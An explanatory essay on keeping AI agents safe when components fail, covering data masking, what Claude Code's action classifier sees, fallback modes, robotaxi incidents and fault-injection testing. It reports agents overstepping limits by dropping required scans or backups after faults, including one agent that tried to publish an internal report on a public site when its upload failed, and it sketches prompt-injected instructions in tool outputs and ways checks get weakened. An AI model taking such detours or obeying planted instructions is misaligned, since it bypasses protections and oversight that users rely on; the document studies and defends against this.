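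Users could see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. The fault may also have exposed billing details for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window: names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. It did not expose full card numbers. OpenAI does not explain why, but the affected pages and emails most likely used records that held only the last four digits. If so, masking limited the harm from an unforeseen bug. Masking could not have protected the conversation titles, because the service has to show them to their owner. Such data needs a check on who is requesting it, and OpenAI added one that compares cached data with the requesting user.

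In November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that analysed visits to OpenAI's developer website, and exported a dataset. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the dataset may have contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. The breach did not expose conversations, passwords, access keys or payment details. In December, OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had visited the site or contacted the help centre.

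Coarsening helped here, since the dataset gave each user's city instead of an exact location. But OpenAI warned that attackers could use the names and email addresses to write convincing fraudulent messages. Counting visits usually requires only a way to tell users apart, such as a random token. If OpenAI had sent Mixpanel tokens and kept the names and email addresses itself, the thief would have had no addresses to write to. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, which protects against another breach there but not at a different supplier that holds the same fields.

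### Removing what could mislead a checker

Withholding information can also protect a decision. Claude Code's action classifier judges overreach better when it doesn't see the agent's prose or the tools' outputs, so it is given only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to judge and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the classifier.

Anthropic removes tool outputs from the classifier's input mainly because attackers can plant instructions in them. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent might try to follow it. The classifier doesn't receive the file, so the instruction can't influence its decision. It also doesn't need the file to judge the action, because sending passwords to an outside address is suspicious whatever the reason.

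The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a search from one it made up. Removing still more information was worse overall: a version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

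A checker benefits from more information when the source is trustworthy. In the Caper experiment, the approving model made better decisions when it saw what a command had done, but Caper's own program measured those effects. A tool's output, in contrast, may contain text that an attacker wrote.

A checker for refunds should see the shop's refund policy, the order record and the proposed payment, but not the customer's message. The shop can't copy Anthropic's rule of showing the classifier the user's messages, because Claude Code's user is the person in charge, while the refund agent's messages come from customers, some of whom have a reason to lie. Without the message, though, the checker would miss mistakes such as a refund for order 4417 when the customer wrote 4471. To catch these, the loop program can extract the order number from the message with a simple pattern and pass the checker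 only those four digits.

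## How degraded operation can remove safeguards

Suppose the program that checks refunds stops responding, and the loop program has a fallback (a substitute path for when the normal one fails) that sends refunds straight to the payment provider. In this degraded mode, customers still get their money and error counts stay low, but the system has lost a check without losing any of its power to do harm, so nothing stops a refund to the wrong person.

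### The case against fallbacks

Reliability engineers distrusted fallbacks long before AI agents existed. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an essay by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why Amazon almost never uses them and describes an outage from about 2001. Amazon's website had started showing shipping speeds beside its products. The speeds came from a supply-chain database that couldn't handle a query for every page view, so each web server cached recent results. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

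This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. No page on the site would load, because the web servers were all waiting for the database. Amazon's fulfilment centres used the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, the pages would have loaded without shipping speeds.

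A test on one server would not have found the problem, because it appeared only when many caches failed together. Gabrielson also points out that a fallback must be worse than the main path in some way, or engineers would use it all the time. Amazon's team knew their fallback's weakness, since they had built the cache to keep that load off the database. The same reasoning applies to the refund checker, which the shop wouldn't need if it could safely pay refunds without it.

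Amazon prefers to make the main path more reliable, or to let the calling program handle the error and try again. It also sends data out before anyone needs it. For example, its servers receive login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the service that issues the credentials goes down. This improves availability but makes a faulty agent harder to contain, because an agent with such a credential would keep its authority for hours.

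Doing less is usually safer than doing the same thing another way. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests answering reads from copies of a database and queuing writes while the main database is down. The shop could do this by showing order records and holding refunds. These modes add little load and give the agent no new power, so Gabrielson's objections apply less to them.

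Where a fallback is essential, Gabrielson says engineers should run it in production as often as possible. Suppose the shop sends 1% of its 10,000 daily calls, or 100 calls, through a backup tool, and a bug gives each of those calls a 5% chance of failing. The chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. But sending 1% of the traffic would not have exposed Amazon's problem, because the database could easily have handled that much. Gabrielson recommends running both paths continuously, which also tests capacity.

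The 2001 outage suggests two further conditions for a fallback. It needs enough capacity for everyone who might use it at once, and its failure must not stop anything more important than the feature it backs up. An agent's fallback must also keep every protection that the main path had, but agents that choose their own fallbacks often pick ones that lack some of those protections.

### When the failed part is the protection

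Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested what agents do when only a protective service fails. They wrote 12 task templates, four each for changing files, uploading files and querying a database. Each task required a protection, such as copying a file before changing it, scanning a file before uploading it, or validating access before running a query. In 756 runs, seven models attempted the tasks with no faults, with faults injected at random, and with faults aimed at the protective service. The researchers judged each run by its actual effects, such as which files reached the destination, and ignored what the agent claimed.

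| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Runs that lost a protection | Lost it after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 84 (33.5%) | 0 |
| Random faults | 247 | 92 (37.2%) | 9 |
| Faults in the protective service | 249 | 123 (49.4%) | 41 |

Subtracting the last column leaves 84, 83 and 82 runs. So in every condition, about a third of the runs lost a protection in a way that no fault had caused, and the targeted faults added another sixth. Fixing how agents recover from faults would therefore solve only part of the problem.

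Targeted faults raised the rate of lost protection by 58 percentage points for Qwen Plus and 22 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it usually hadn't applied one. It skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults.

An attacker could exploit this behaviour without writing any malicious instructions. Suppose two applications share a quota of requests to a file scanner. An attacker who controls one application can use up the quota, leaving the other application's agent with a working upload tool but no scanner. The agent then has to decide for itself whether to upload a file without a scan.

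### Why success rates hide the loss

In 39 of the 50 runs that dropped a protection after a fault, the agent still completed the task. The user asked for an upload and the file arrived, so a test that checks only for the file records a success. In a later experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which protective services also failed, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 of its tasks, but only 19 with the protection in place. Qwen Plus completed 30 tasks, but only 7 with the protection in place.

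An operator who chose between models by completion rate would pick V4 Pro and see nothing wrong with it. Completion rates can also reward the wrong behaviour, because an agent that uploads a file when the scanner is down scores higher than one that stops. Operators should separately count completions in which the safeguards stayed in place, using records from the systems the agent acted on.

Agents dropped a protection almost as often when told that the service providing it had failed as when its status was unknown. In another 1,296 runs with four of the models, Ma and colleagues varied what the agent learned when a protective service failed. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when the status was unknown.

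The researchers also gave agents signed evidence of whether the protection was in place, and a tool to verify the signature. When the status was unknown, this cut dropped protections from 6 to 0 for DeepSeek Flash but made no improvement for GPT-4o mini. In 68 runs, agents went ahead with an unprotected operation after the tool had confirmed that the protection was missing. Every dropped protection followed a new response that the model wrote after the failure, so the agents had not just sent the next call too early.

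Knowing that a scan has failed changes what an agent is likely to do, but the agent can still upload because it has the upload tool and instructions to upload. Repeated failures made matters worse for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36 when it failed up to three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, and with up to three failures it always gave up on the protection after the first failure.

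GPT-4o mini and the Qwen series date from 2024 and the two GPT-4.1 models from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But the two DeepSeek models are from 2026, and one of them was among the worst affected.

### ARGUS: carrying the protection into the new plan

Ma and colleagues' remedy, called ARGUS, lets the agent change its plan but not the conditions attached to its actions. For an agent that has to scan and upload a report, it works as follows:

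1. Keep the obligations apart from the plan. The operator writes a contract stating that no file may leave without a clean scan and valid authorisation. The contract applies to the act of uploading, whichever tool performs it, so the agent can't escape it by switching tools.
2. Tie evidence to a version. A clean scan counts only for the file contents and destination that it covered. If the agent edits one line afterwards, the evidence lapses. For a backup, ARGUS looks for an identical copy of the original file, because a backup tool can run without producing one.
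3. Try the new plan on shadow state, a private copy of the files and records. If the agent proposes to edit a file and then copy it, the trial fails, because the original is already gone when the copy is made. Copying first passes. A plan that passes receives a single-use identifier tied to the state of the system at that moment.
4. Recheck at commit. Before each real action, ARGUS looks at the current files and authorisation again. If something relevant has changed, it refuses and the agent needs a new plan.

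In symbols, the obligations still outstanding for an action a in state s are

U = {o ∈ O(P, a, s) : o is not valid given E and s}.

P is the contract, O(P, a, s) is the set of obligations it attaches to the action, and E is the evidence collected so far. The action goes ahead only if U, the set of obligations that E doesn't yet satisfy, is empty. A failed scan adds nothing to E, so the scanning obligation stays in U however the agent rewrites its plan. Any authorisation the agent has obtained stays valid, so the agent doesn't have to start again.

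The fourth step mattered most when permissions changed during a run. In 112 scripted cases, the authority for an action lapsed or changed after planning, for example because somebody revoked it. A version of ARGUS that did not recheck authority let all 112 actions through, while a version that did blocked them all.

In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues ran 864 trials with four models, comparing no defence, blocking with a generic refusal, and blocking with guidance on what was missing and how to supply it. All 97 losses of protection happened without a defence. The researchers acknowledge that a gate should achieve this when every action passes through it. The result doesn't show that an operator could put such a gate in front of every tool in a working company. ARGUS also can't enforce an obligation that nobody wrote into the contract.

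The completion rates are more informative. With the protective service failing, two models finished this many tasks safely:

| Model | Blocking alone | Blocking plus guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 (26%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 (78%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |

The agents had the same tools in all three set-ups, so GPT-4o mini could have found a safe route under blocking alone, but it usually didn't. The evidence of a gain is firmer for DeepSeek Flash than for GPT-4o mini, whose confidence interval reaches zero when the runs are matched by task. Most of the benefit probably comes from guidance and little from the trial on shadow state, since ARGUS approved only 23 plans in the whole experiment.

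Guidance barely helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the model completed nearly everything under blocking alone. Without a gate, it lost its protection in 17 of 36 runs. It could evidently find a safe route, but often took an unsafe one when nothing prevented it. For a model like this, a strict gate barely reduces how much it completes.

### Detours and weaker checks in Claude Code

Anthropic describes a similar workaround inside the company. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Colleagues could have opened the report there, but so could anyone else. Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to make anything public. The auto-mode classifier blocked the action, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. This is a single case from a company describing its own product, but it closely matches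 the pattern in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

Claude Code's own fallback can weaken a check. After its classifier repeatedly blocks actions, Claude Code returns to manual approval, although in Anthropic's experiment people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. Users may do better than those testers, because three blocks in a row give them a warning the testers never received, and they may have information the classifier lacks. Still, it would be safer to keep the classifier running and require both its approval and the user's for the actions it has just blocked.

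The loss of protection is larger if the user responds to the blocks by leaving auto mode. Anthropic reports that 5% of active command-line users have a standing rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. Auto mode suspends these rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it. A user who switches to the ordinary prompts, expecting more control, may therefore find that many commands run with neither a classifier check nor a prompt.

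### Replacing the model with a weaker one

Operators also keep a second model for when the first is unavailable, as AWS recommends for agents. The backup receives the same tools and credentials, often halfway through a task, but may handle protections quite differently. If an operator's main model were DeepSeek Flash and the backup GPT-4.1 mini, Ma and colleagues' results with targeted faults suggest that the share of runs with no protection from the start could rise from 0 to 25 in 36. The agent would still complete tasks, so the operator might not notice the change.

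A model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will keep its protections when safeguards fail. Judging by the names, Flash is the lighter of the two DeepSeek models, but it kept its protections far more reliably than V4 Pro. An operator has to test the backup model with failing safeguards, and should give it fewer permissions than the main model until it passes.

A developer might also substitute a weaker model on purpose. When a safety filter flags a request, the system could send it to a model that knows less about, say, breaking into computers. This reduces the harm from a dangerous request if the weaker model can't help with it. Unlike a refusal, it also gives an answer to someone whose harmless request was flagged by mistake.

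Whether it is worth diverting flagged requests to a weaker model depends on how many harmless requests the filter diverts too. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, and the filter flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It diverts 90 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If the weaker model gets 5% more of its answers wrong, the harmless requests produce about 500 extra mistakes. In a chat, these are mostly a nuisance if the developer tells users about the switch so they know to check the answer, but in an agent, some of them will be wrong refunds or deleted files. The tools an agent uses to make changes should therefore go into preview mode when the weaker model takes over.

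The ten dangerous requests that the filter misses still reach the stronger model, so substitution can't replace that model's own safeguards. Substitution also gives the people who sent the other 90 an answer from a weaker model. If that model is easier to talk out of its rules, its answers could be more useful to them than a refusal from the stronger one.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

Stopping when in doubt can keep an agent from taking dangerous detours, but the agent may still need to be able to act in order to stop safely. A stationary driverless car, for example, can be in the way and has to move to get out of it.

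On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what followed from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. Times are in seconds after the taxi hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Its software classifies this as a side impact. |
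| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her trapped underneath. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving. |
| 5.8 | A wheel slips against her legs, and the software begins to slow the car. |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

Pulling over was itself a degraded mode. Engineers call its goal a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was meant to either pull over or stay put, depending on the type and severity of the collision. It misclassified the collision and pulled over when it should have stayed put. A second degraded mode, triggered by the slipping wheel, then limited the harm by stopping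 the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

The car chose its degraded mode using the same perception that had just failed. After a fault, the default should be the response that needs the least information to be safe, which here was to stay where the car had stopped. Waiting would have caused little delay, since the remote staff connected about three seconds after the first stop. Koopman argues that a brief wait for them was justified despite any pressure to keep traffic moving. He suspects that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking roads influenced the design.

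Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said a car running the corrected version would have remained stationary. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles, which is rare enough for ordinary test driving to miss.

### The Waymo cars that waited

Two years later, in the same city, driverless taxis caused harm by stopping. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo told the state regulator that at around 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited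 at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*. Many cars probably stalled more than once, since Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800. That fleet size is hard to reconcile with accounts that describe the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

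According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, the stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. By the time of a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

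The trouble came from many cars requesting confirmation at once, as with Amazon's web servers and the supply-chain database, though each request was sensible on its own. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute, and 10 requests a minute normally arrive. If a power cut triples that to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask waits 15 minutes. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early on, when it had fewer cars, and said afterwards that it was adjusting them to its current scale.

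The 7,000 successful crossings don't show that the cars that waited for help could have crossed safely without it, because cars presumably asked for help at the more doubtful junctions. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. Whether that is safe depends on how often the remote workers had been correcting the cars rather than just agreeing with them.

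The design lacked a good response for when no reply came from remote staff. A car that has waited a minute for a reply could move to the kerb if it has a clear view all round and hasn't hit anything. After a collision, moving to the kerb can be the wrong response, as in the Cruise case, where that manoeuvre injured the pedestrian. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules that would require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff would help, but a large enough earthquake could overwhelm them or cut their connection, so the cars still need a safe response when no reply comes.

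### Choosing to fail closed or open

The rule for entering a degraded mode compared the cost of a needless restriction with the loss from a real fault. When a check can't run, the cost of blocking an action also grows with time. Let q be the probability that the unchecked action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of each hour that a harmless action has to wait. Blocking remains the cheaper choice until the wait exceeds

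T = qL / ((1 − q)c).

Suppose a £40 refund has a 2% chance of being wrong, and delaying it costs the shop 10p an hour in goodwill. T is then 0.80/0.098, or about eight hours. The shop should therefore fail closed when its refund checker goes down and have a person review the held refunds the same day. If the action were crossing a junction while a fire engine waited behind, c would be so large that T could be only seconds, even with a large L.

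The value of q should be based on what happens during failures, because an attacker may have caused the failure. If half of the refund requests that arrive while the checker is down are fraudulent, T rises to 400 hours. A check meant to stop attackers should almost always fail closed, since otherwise attackers can get past it by breaking it.

Whether anyone can undo the action, or the delay, settles many cases without any figures:

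| | Waiting does little harm | Waiting does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can undo the action | Fail closed if a person will soon be free, otherwise open | Fail open, and review afterwards |
| Nobody can undo the action | Fail closed | Use a limited action that staff approved in advance |

The case in the bottom-right cell is the hardest. Suppose the program that checks outgoing emails is down when the shop learns that a kettle it sells can catch fire. A wrong email can't be recalled, but delaying the warning could lead to a fire. The shop could keep a fixed warning that staff have already approved, which the loop program can send to everyone who bought the product. The agent doesn't write the email or choose the recipients, so there are very few errors left for the missing check to catch.

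Failing open also needs a limit. If the shop decides to pay small refunds while the checker is down, the loop program can stop at a total of £200, which caps the loss however long the outage lasts. Similarly, a robotaxi operator can keep no more cars on the road than its remote staff could help at once in an emergency. Waymo moved in this direction during a storm in November 2026, when it reduced its fleet before suspending the service. However, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists one car that still blocked traffic at a flooded junction.

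## Combining and testing the three restrictions

A refund cap or a pre-approved warning deals with one fault. The shop must also decide in advance which restrictions apply together, who may lift them and what to tell customers in the meantime.

### Five modes for the refund agent

| Mode | Trigger | What the agent may still do | Who may lift it | What the customer is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No known fault | Everything, within its refund limit and without card numbers | Nobody needs to | Nothing special |
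| Reduced fields | The redactor is down, or a customer reports seeing someone else's details | Look up orders and pay refunds, without staff notes, names or addresses | The loop program after downtime, a manager after a leak | "I can refund your order. A colleague will handle changes of address." |
| Preview only | The fraud check is down, or refunds on an order exceed its price | Read, and prepare refunds and emails for staff to release | The loop program after downtime, a manager after a wrong refund | "Your refund is waiting for a check. We will confirm it by tomorrow evening." |
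| Quarantined | The agent has read something false or malicious | Nothing that leaves its sandbox | A manager, after staff have repaired its memory and tested a copy | "A colleague is taking over this conversation." |
| Stopped | Losses reach a set limit, the log is unavailable, or staff use the off switch | Nothing | A manager, after checking every unfinished refund | A fixed notice that refunds are paused and requests are saved |

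Quarantine applies to one copy of the agent and whatever has used its output, while stopping applies to every copy. The loop program applies all the restrictions, and the agent can't lift any of them.

The modes restrict different things, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. Reducing the fields limits what the agent can reveal but still lets it pay, while preview-only mode stops it from paying without limiting what it can reveal. If the redactor and the fraud check fail together, the shop needs both restrictions. The loop program should therefore store separate settings for previews, fields and isolation, and treat the mode names as labels for common combinations. If each setting is either on or off, there are 2³ = 8 combinations, few enough to test them all.

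AWS recommends composite alarms, which combine signals from several stages of an agent's work into one measure of health. They suit a large system where no single signal is reliable. But the loop program can't determine from a low health score whether to withhold names or hold payments, so the shop should also tie each trigger to its own restriction.

AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* adds that operators should log which model and which retrieval method produced each answer. The refund agent's log should also record the mode. If staff discover at 5 p.m. that the redactor has been failing since noon, they can use the log to list the affected conversations.

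### Three faults

Suppose the fraud check stops responding. After five timeouts, the loop program switches to preview only, and the agent's refunds go into a queue. When the check recovers, the program should run each held refund through it before issuing the refund, since a fraudster may have caused the outage. The program should also send the held refunds to the check slowly, or the backlog could bring it down again.

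When the redactor goes down, refunds can continue on the listed fields alone. Customers' messages are harder to handle because the agent has to read them to help, and people sometimes include card numbers. A simple pattern can mask any long run of digits without the redactor, but it won't catch sensitive details written in words, such as a diagnosis.

A false policy in an agent's memory, such as "refund kettles in full", causes no timeouts, and a preview of a £40 kettle refund looks normal to anyone who doesn't ask whether the kettle was faulty. The first sign may therefore be a rise in kettle refunds. Staff should then hold refunds from every copy of the agent, trace which copies read the rule, quarantine those and return the others to normal. A repaired copy should return in preview-only mode, so that staff can compare its first decisions with the real policy before it pays anyone.

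Any of these switches can interrupt a refund halfway. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, deliberately interrupted agents' actions and compared the target system's record of what happened with the agent software's record. In 200 tests where a request arrived again, either after a crash or as a duplicate, each of three simple set-ups repeated the action 117 times. The full set-up never repeated it, because it gave each action a permanent identifier that the target could recognise.

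When Xu switched off the step that queries the target about interrupted actions, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 tests with a crash just after the action. The shop's program should therefore check every unfinished refund with the payment provider before it reports that the agent has stopped. Xu tested a small database on one machine, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The full set-up handled about a seventh as many actions as the simplest one in the same time.

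### An invented hour of wrong refunds

The figures for this shop are invented. Suppose it pays 1,000 refunds of £40 in an hour, and a fault makes 20% of them wrong. If nobody acts and the shop recovers none of the money, it loses

1,000 × 0.2 × £40 = £8,000.

If the loop program switches to preview after 15 minutes, 250 refunds have already gone out and the shop has lost £2,000. The remaining 750 include 150 wrong ones, worth £6,000. How much of the £6,000 the shop saves depends on what happens to the previews.

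| Response after 15 minutes | Further loss | Total loss | Total if the fault affects one of four equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £6,000 | £8,000 | £2,000 |
| Hold every refund | £0 | £2,000 | £500 |
| Reviewers who catch 13.6% | £5,184 | £7,184 | £1,796 |
| A check that catches 89% | £660 | £2,660 | £665 |

The two catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous shell commands, and the rates for refunds could be very different. Staff might catch more errors because they know their own orders better than the testers knew the planted commands, or fewer because a wrong refund can look exactly like a right one.

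More generally, the total loss is

sNfv × [1 − k(1 − t)],

where s is the share of traffic that the fault affects, N the number of refunds, f the fraction that are wrong, v the value of each, t the fraction of the hour before the switch, and k the catch rate afterwards. Because the formula multiplies k by 1 − t, a fast switch is worth little if the review behind it is poor. Switching after 7.5 minutes instead of 15 saves another £890 with the 89% check, but only £136 with the reviewers.

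Holding refunds also delays the 600 of the 750 that are correct. If each hour's delay costs 10p in goodwill per refund, the shop loses £60 an hour. Holding everything is therefore cheaper than relying on the 89% check only if staff can fix the fault and release the refunds within 11 hours (£660/£60). This assumes that the check lets every correct refund through at once, which favours the check.

Manual review adds a staffing problem. At one minute per refund, reviewing 1,000 an hour would take about 17 people. Five people could review only 225 of the 750 refunds in the remaining 45 minutes, leaving 525 in the queue.

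Dividing the service into cells also cuts the cost of delay, but only if staff can tell which cell is faulty. If they can, they hold 150 correct refunds, which costs £15 an hour. If they can't, they have to hold refunds in all four cells, including about 712 correct ones, which costs £71 an hour.

### How the restrictions interfere

A preview can disclose sensitive data. Staff who approve an email, and anyone who later reads the approval record, may see the customer's name, address and complaint. The shop could show tokens instead and let staff click to reveal a name, with the program logging each click.

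Masking the preview can break the fingerprint check that ties an approval to a text. If staff approve "Dear CUSTOMER_17" and the program tries to send "Dear Maryam Shah", the fingerprints differ and the program refuses to send the message. The program should compute the fingerprint from the full text and mask only the copy on the screen. Staff then depend on the program to match each token to the right person, so it should check the name against the order record before showing the preview.

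Redaction can also hide what a reviewer needs. If a message about Maryam Shah's order is signed "Daniel" and both names are replaced with CUSTOMER_17, the reviewer can't see that they differ. The loop program can compare the names before redaction and add "signature does not match the account" to the preview. It makes only the comparisons somebody thought to include, so a few staff still need permission to open the full record.

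Isolation can cut the monitor off from the agent's logs. If staff quarantine the agent by blocking all traffic from its machine, the log entries stop too, and a monitor that counts errors will count none. The loop program should run outside the quarantine, keep a one-way path open for log entries and treat missing entries as a fault.

Requiring a log entry for every action creates a different risk, which is that a logging failure can stop the work. Xu's full set-up would not mark an action as finished without a sealed record of it. When Xu made the writing of those records fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. Stopping is still right for refunds, since staff can't trace payments that nobody recorded, but it means that a full disk on the log server could stop the shop's refunds.

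### Breaking things on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately break one part of a system and observe what the rest does. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, notes that many faults are too rare, timing-dependent or unsafe to wait for in live service. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces injecting failures into production systems back to Netflix, and describes itself as the first systematic use of that approach to evaluate agents.

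Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three systems of cooperating agents. They changed the agents' instructions, rewrote one agent's output before another received it, and misdirected or duplicated messages. Their robustness score is

tasks solved with the fault / tasks solved without it.

MetaGPT, a system that writes software in a fixed sequence of steps, still scored over 93% when messages were duplicated or misdirected, because ordinary code filtered out the bad messages. Faulty plans reduced its score to between 44% and 56%, while Table-Critic, in which one agent judges another's answers about tables, stayed above 89%. Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's loop of criticism and correction. That is plausible, but the two systems did different kinds of work, so the difference in scores could also come from the tasks.

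A cleaner comparison used two models in the same system. The researchers told Table-Critic's judging agent to trust the other agent unconditionally, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. The system scored 71% with DeepSeek-V3 but 6% with GPT-5, which is stronger on ordinary tasks but followed the bad instruction more faithfully. A check that exists only in a prompt can therefore be lost when somebody edits the prompt, and a better model may not make up for the loss, so the shop's fraud check belongs in code.

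The shop could start with these tests, on a copy of the system that can't pay real money:

| Injected fault | What should happen | Problem the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The fraud check times out | Preview only | The agent pays by another route |
| The fraud check approves everything | An invented bad refund gets through, which triggers preview only | The program trusts a check that no longer checks |
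| The redactor returns text unchanged | Reduced fields | Nobody notices until a customer complains |
| Memory contains a false policy | Quarantine for the copies that read it | The quarantine is too narrow or too wide |
| The provider pays but its reply is lost | The program asks the provider what happened | The customer is paid twice |
| The provider reports success without paying | No confirmation email until the payment appears | The customer is told something false |
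| The log is unavailable | Stopped | The monitor mistakes silence for health |

Existing tools cover some of these faults better than others. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, but does not yet support memory faults. MAS-FIRE's memory faults remove information rather than add false information, so the shop would probably have to plant the false kettle rule itself.

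Bug reports give some idea of which tool faults are common. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* sorted 57,240 discussions from public tool projects and injected faults in the proportions it found. About 71% of the faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% were permanent: the tool kept failing until someone fixed it, so another retry wouldn't have helped. The true share of permanent faults is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a fault they can reproduce.

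The test plan should account for how much harm a fault can do as well as how often it occurs. A rare fault that sends a payment to the wrong customer deserves more tests than a common one that delays an account look-up.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines a further difficulty, which is deciding what an agent did wrong once it has relied on a false result. It tests retail and airline agents with faults such as a flight change that reports success but alters nothing. If the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, it may have ignored evidence to the contrary, or it may not have seen any yet.

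In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs, and afterwards in the other 27. Telling agents to weigh evidence more carefully can't fix the cases where it comes too late. In those cases, a program has to fetch the evidence sooner, for instance by looking up a payment before releasing the email that confirms it.

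### What to measure

A test that records only whether the agent finished misses most of the loss of quality. In the study based on bug reports, agents completed at least 88% of runs under faults in every set-up, where "completed" meant that the run had not crashed or exceeded a limit. Their average score for task quality, however, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models completed 91% of faulted runs and the smaller one 96%, a gap that could be chance.

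Tests that check only whether an agent completed its task can also miss a lost protection. In the second experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents finished the task in 284 of the 314 runs where they dropped a protection after a fault.

Partial credit gives more detail but has the same weakness. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, define a Graceful Degradation Score:

GDS = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the agent completes part i of the task correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Khanal and colleagues used the score to measure how much of a task agents finish as tasks get longer. They injected no faults, so despite its name, the score does not measure the effect of failing components. Across ten models, the average score for software tasks fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on those that take two hours or more. For document processing,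 it fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71.

Suppose the shop gives a weight of 0.1 to reading the message, 0.2 to finding the order, 0.5 to paying the refund and 0.2 to emailing the customer. If the fraud check is down, an agent that pays anyway scores 1, while one that holds the refund and emails the customer scores 0.5. Giving no credit for an unchecked payment would only lower the first agent's score to 0.5, so the two would tie. To rank the second agent higher, the shop would have to count lost protections separately.

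Khanal and colleagues also define a Meltdown Onset Point, the step at which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop or contradict itself. They look for it in the mixture of tools the agent has called recently:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of the last five calls that went to tool i. H is 0 when all five calls went to the same tool and rises as the calls spread across more tools. The onset point is the first step at which H is above a threshold and has risen sharply over five steps.

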